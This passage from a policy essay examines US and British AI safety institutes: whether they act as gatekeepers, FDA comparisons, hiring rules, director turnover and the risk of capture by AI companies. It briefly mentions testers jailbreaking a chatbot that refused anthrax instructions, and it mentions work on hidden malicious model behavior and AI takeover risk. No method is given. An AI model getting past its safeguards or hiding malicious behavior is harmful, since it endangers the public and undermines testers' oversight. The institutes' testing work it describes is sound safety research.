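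By this definition, none of the national institutes is a gatekeeper. The US center and its British counterpart can run experiments, but no release depends on the results. The EU office can act against a model already on the market, but companies do not need its approval to release one. The Great American AI Act would license auditors rather than models. An auditor would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, much as FDA reviewers do for a drug. But, as Transformer points out, the company would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

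Carpenter and Ezell see several problems with simply copying the FDA:

- **The product is hard to define.** A pill has a fixed formula, but developers keep updating models and other companies build tools around them. A regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval.
- **The harms are poorly understood.** A drug trial can count deaths and side effects in a known group of patients. Nobody can run a similar trial for a harm that has never happened, and it may be impossible to put a sensible probability on it.
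- **Risks can spread.** A dangerous drug mostly harms the people who take it, while a model that helps someone attack a computer network can harm people who never used it.
- **Many parties are involved.** One company may train a model, another may modify it and a third may give it access to a bank's systems, so approval of the first company's work might miss the danger.

These are good reasons not to copy the FDA closely, but they don't show that voluntary testing is enough. If harm can spread quickly, catching a problem before release matters more. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make some form of approval more workable.

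The testing institutes could influence how AI is tested even if they never become regulators. The FDA's conceptual power came partly from defining what counted as a good trial, and the US center's draft on uplift could do something similar for AI. Companies need the FDA's approval, but they can ignore the center's guidance unless customers, courts or another agency adopt it.

The export controls on Anthropic's models also show that a government can use a power designed for another purpose to act as a gatekeeper, without creating a dedicated agency. An approval law would at least have to specify who decides, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal.

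Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress may do nothing for a while and then suddenly want a stronger center after something frightening happens or people get hurt. The FDA gained its main powers over new drugs this way, and its staff's earlier work influenced the laws. What the center learns from voluntary testing now could likewise influence a future law.

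## First leaders and first staff at AI safety institutes

To test an advanced AI model well, a government needs people who know roughly what the model's developers know. Governments had very few such people in 2023, so the British and American institutes sought recruits from AI companies and the research groups around them. Britain got special permission to hire quickly and hired many more people than the US. The US center stayed small, and three of its directors have left since the start of 2025.

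### How Britain hired its first researchers

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned against a race to build superhuman AI, was the first chair of the British taskforce that became the institute. He had invested in Anthropic, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that build advanced models. Oliver Ilott, a career civil servant, became director. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's AI adviser, led the institute's setup, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

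The senior technical staff came mostly from companies and universities. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led a governance team at OpenAI. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024) reports that Geoffrey Irving joined as research director after working at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An Oxford professor joined at about the same time.

British civil service jobs normally go to the winner of an open competition. Leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute asked the commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for a faster route. They agreed on "class approvals", which let the institute fill certain kinds of technical job without an open competition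 or separate permission for each person. In return, the institute had to hold several technical and behavioral interviews and report on whom it hired.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 people the institute hired this way between April and October 2025. They included the heads of testing and alignment and the chief information security officer. All 15 had 24-month appointments and the pay or rank of a civil service director, even though some were research or software engineers.

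By June 2026 the AI Security Institute had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its advert for a new director. The director's job paid £100,000 to £162,500, and the institute's 2025 adverts for technical staff typically offered £65,000 to £145,000. Leading AI companies can pay several times as much, so the institute also has to attract people with its work and its access to unreleased models.

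### The dispute over Paul Christiano

In February 2024 the Commerce Department chose Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, as the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Before she left a year later, she reached agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Kelly was not an AI researcher, so it mattered a lot who was chosen as head of AI safety under her.

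Paul Christiano got that job in April 2024. He had run a team at OpenAI that worked on making language models do what people intend, and had helped develop the now standard method of training them on human feedback. He had then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested early versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

A month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign if he was appointed. Its anonymous sources feared that the institute could become less objective because of his links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority.

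This worry had some basis, because NIST's influence depends on people believing that it has no stake in what it measures, and Christiano had publicly put the chance of an AI takeover that kills many or most people at 10% to 20%. But few people had more relevant experience, and someone who thinks a danger is serious can still measure it honestly.

No wave of resignations became public, and Transformer reported in July 2026 that Christiano was still head of AI safety. Much of the center's published work has been about cyberattacks, hidden malicious behavior and Chinese models, so there is little sign that his views on takeover dominated it. The critics may still have judged him correctly, because the center's official focus on "demonstrable risks" left him less room to set its agenda.

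Federal pay limits made hiring harder for the US center than for the British institute. In late 2023 the US government made it easier for agencies to fill AI jobs quickly, and NIST has its own flexible pay bands, but basic pay is still usually capped at a little under $200,000. To address this, a proposal in Congress would let the center pay higher salaries to up to 15 experts.

### Three months of US directors

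Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director in April 2026 and was gone within days. Accounts of the reason differ:

- Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic.
- MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked there.
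- Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded.

The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned in July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department said that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also act as head of the center. Raman had been NIST's director for only three weeks. An official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not done so by early November.

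This turnover has had no clear effect on the center's output. The center kept testing models, and the publishing halt began while Fall was still in charge. ABC News reports that other staff have left, but not how many or why.

Outsiders seem to have trusted the center more for its experts than for its directors. In June, two months after Burns left, Senator Ted Budd wrote in a letter that more research by its "informed experts" would strengthen American AI (Budd 2026). OpenAI also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The Burns episode may have hurt recruitment more than it hurt outside trust, because a researcher at Anthropic would now have good reason to wonder whether a government job would last a week.

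### Britain reshuffles its founders

The British institute's leadership also changed, but most of the new leaders had been there at the start. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott as interim director in 2025. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, the appointment appeared to cement the institute's focus on national security. If so, it was more a result of that focus than its cause, because ministers had renamed the institute and narrowed its range of subjects months earlier.

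In June 2026 the institute advertised for a director and a chief research officer to lead it as equals. De Zoete became director in August, and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce (government biography, *Nate Burnikell*). Leung stepped back from her full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

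At almost the same time, a White House request, not these changes, disrupted the institute's work. The request, described in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), was for AI companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute got its access back after 17 days. It is too soon to know whether the new leaders have affected staff departures or research.

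### Should an institute hire from AI companies?

The main argument for hiring from AI companies is skill. Much of what matters about advanced models is unpublished, and people who have trained them know where they tend to be weak. In May 2026 a *New York Times* reporter watched four of the British institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. When it refused, they attacked it with their own algorithm, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A tester without such skills might have recorded the refusal and stopped there. NASA's early engineers could challenge their contractors because they too had technical skill. Former employees may also be tougher on a company than outsiders, especially if they left because they thought it was careless.

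These recruits, however, may share their old employers' blind spots. If nearly everyone at an institute learned to recognize dangerous models at the same few laboratories, they may all overlook the same danger. Some may own shares in a company they test or hope to work there later. The 24-month appointments make such hopes more likely, although they also bring in people with up-to-date knowledge. The public may distrust the testers because of these ties, even if every tester is honest.

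Both arguments are strong, but they apply to different parts of the work. An institute whose staff had no company experience would probably run poor tests. The objections matter most when staff decide which risks to study, whether a result is serious and whether to publish it. Institutes could reduce the danger by requiring staff to sell their company shares, keeping them off tests of recent employers, and including people from universities, security agencies and public health in these decisions. These measures would not have saved Burns, because his critics objected to his employer.

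### What the history of older agencies suggests

The comparisons below are inferences. Both institutes are only three years old, and neither has had a second generation of staff to inherit anything.

**In Britain, early staff are already choosing later ones.** Ilott, the founding director, was the senior official responsible for filling the director's job in 2026, and it went to de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute with him. Ilott now leads an AI taskforce at the center of government (Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026). Konstantin Sietzy, who used to run talent and operations at the institute, now leads one of its research units (AIDAQ's *Konstantin Sietzy*). Because the class approvals rely on technical interviews instead of open competition, the existing experts probably have a lot of say over who joins them. This resembles the Forest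 Service, which promoted from within and chose people who would fit.

The Forest Service kept its rangers for whole careers, but many of the institute's staff have two-year appointments. The institute is also small enough for a few departures to change it. If its researchers think alike, they may have learned to at OpenAI or Oxford before they joined, just as rangers may have learned more from forestry schools than from Pinchot. At the US center, the White House has shown that it can overrule anyone's choice of director.

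**No US director has stayed long enough to shape the institute's culture much, but some scientists have.** Kelly had a year, Fall three months and Burns a few days. In the UK, Ilott had about two years, which could be long enough, since William Ruckelshaus set the EPA's enforcement posture in a first term of under two and a half. Carpenter's work on older agencies also suggests looking at staff below the director. Christiano and Irving both joined in early 2024, and each outlasted at least one director. If anyone has set lasting routines for testing models, it is probably scientists like them.

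AI changes so fast, though, that a routine from 2024 may be useless by 2027. Rangers could follow the same grazing rules for decades, but a test for AI models has to be replaced once they pass it easily. The habits most likely to last are therefore general ones, such as trying hard to break a model's safeguards before calling it safe, or publishing methods so that others can check them.

The British institute has a reputation with several audiences. AI companies list its findings in their safety reports, other governments' institutes use its free testing software, Inspect, and it has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside research teams. Its hiring rules are a small example of how Carpenter thinks agencies gain freedom. It started with a pilot, reported the results, and persuaded the Civil Service Commission to allow it more exceptions, which the commission calls "earned autonomy".

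But these audiences are mostly specialists, and some receive its money, whereas rural mail delivery had the support of millions of farmers. Carpenter also thinks an agency must offer something nobody else can, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. The US center also has supporters in Congress and industry, but they have not gotten its assessments published again.

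**The institutes' dependence on AI companies looks partly like co-optation.** The TVA needed the land-grant colleges to reach farmers, and it filled its farm department with their people. The institutes need AI companies for models and recruits. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised for a Chief Research Officer with the credibility to deal directly with the leading laboratories. This requirement is sensible, but it may rule out a candidate whom those laboratories dislike. OpenAI's support for a bigger US center also resembles the railroads' praise for the Interstate Commerce Commission.

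The comparison fails because the colleges got the TVA to change its land policy, while there is no public evidence that a company has gotten either institute to drop a subject or soften a finding. The companies also compete with one another, so no single company controls access as the colleges did in their states. The US government, not a company, interrupted British testing and stopped the American center's reports. The companies have the means to influence the institutes, but so far there is much better evidence of political influence.

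### What to look for by 2030

By 2030 most of the people hired in 2023 and 2024 will probably have left. If they had a lasting effect, their successors should still judge evidence similarly, even after the models, ministers and testing methods have changed. Dated hiring records and test protocols could show whether the similarity came from the founders. Researchers could start with the 15 people on the Civil Service Commission's list and find out how many stayed past 2027, whom they hired and how many went to work for companies they had tested.

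A new assignment would be an even better test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British AI testing firms grow, which they acknowledge would go beyond its current job. If staff resisted that work even when it came with funding, as the FBI once resisted narcotics cases, they would probably have a mission in Wilson's sense. The early hires would look less important if staff took the work on willingly because a minister asked.

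For the US center, the best sign that the first staff's culture had lasted would be a critical report on a leading American model, published under a director who had not worked with them. It would also help to compare the center with Japan's and South Korea's institutes, which began with different leaders and staff. If all the institutes test models in much the same way by 2030, the technology and the profession are better explanations than their first hires.
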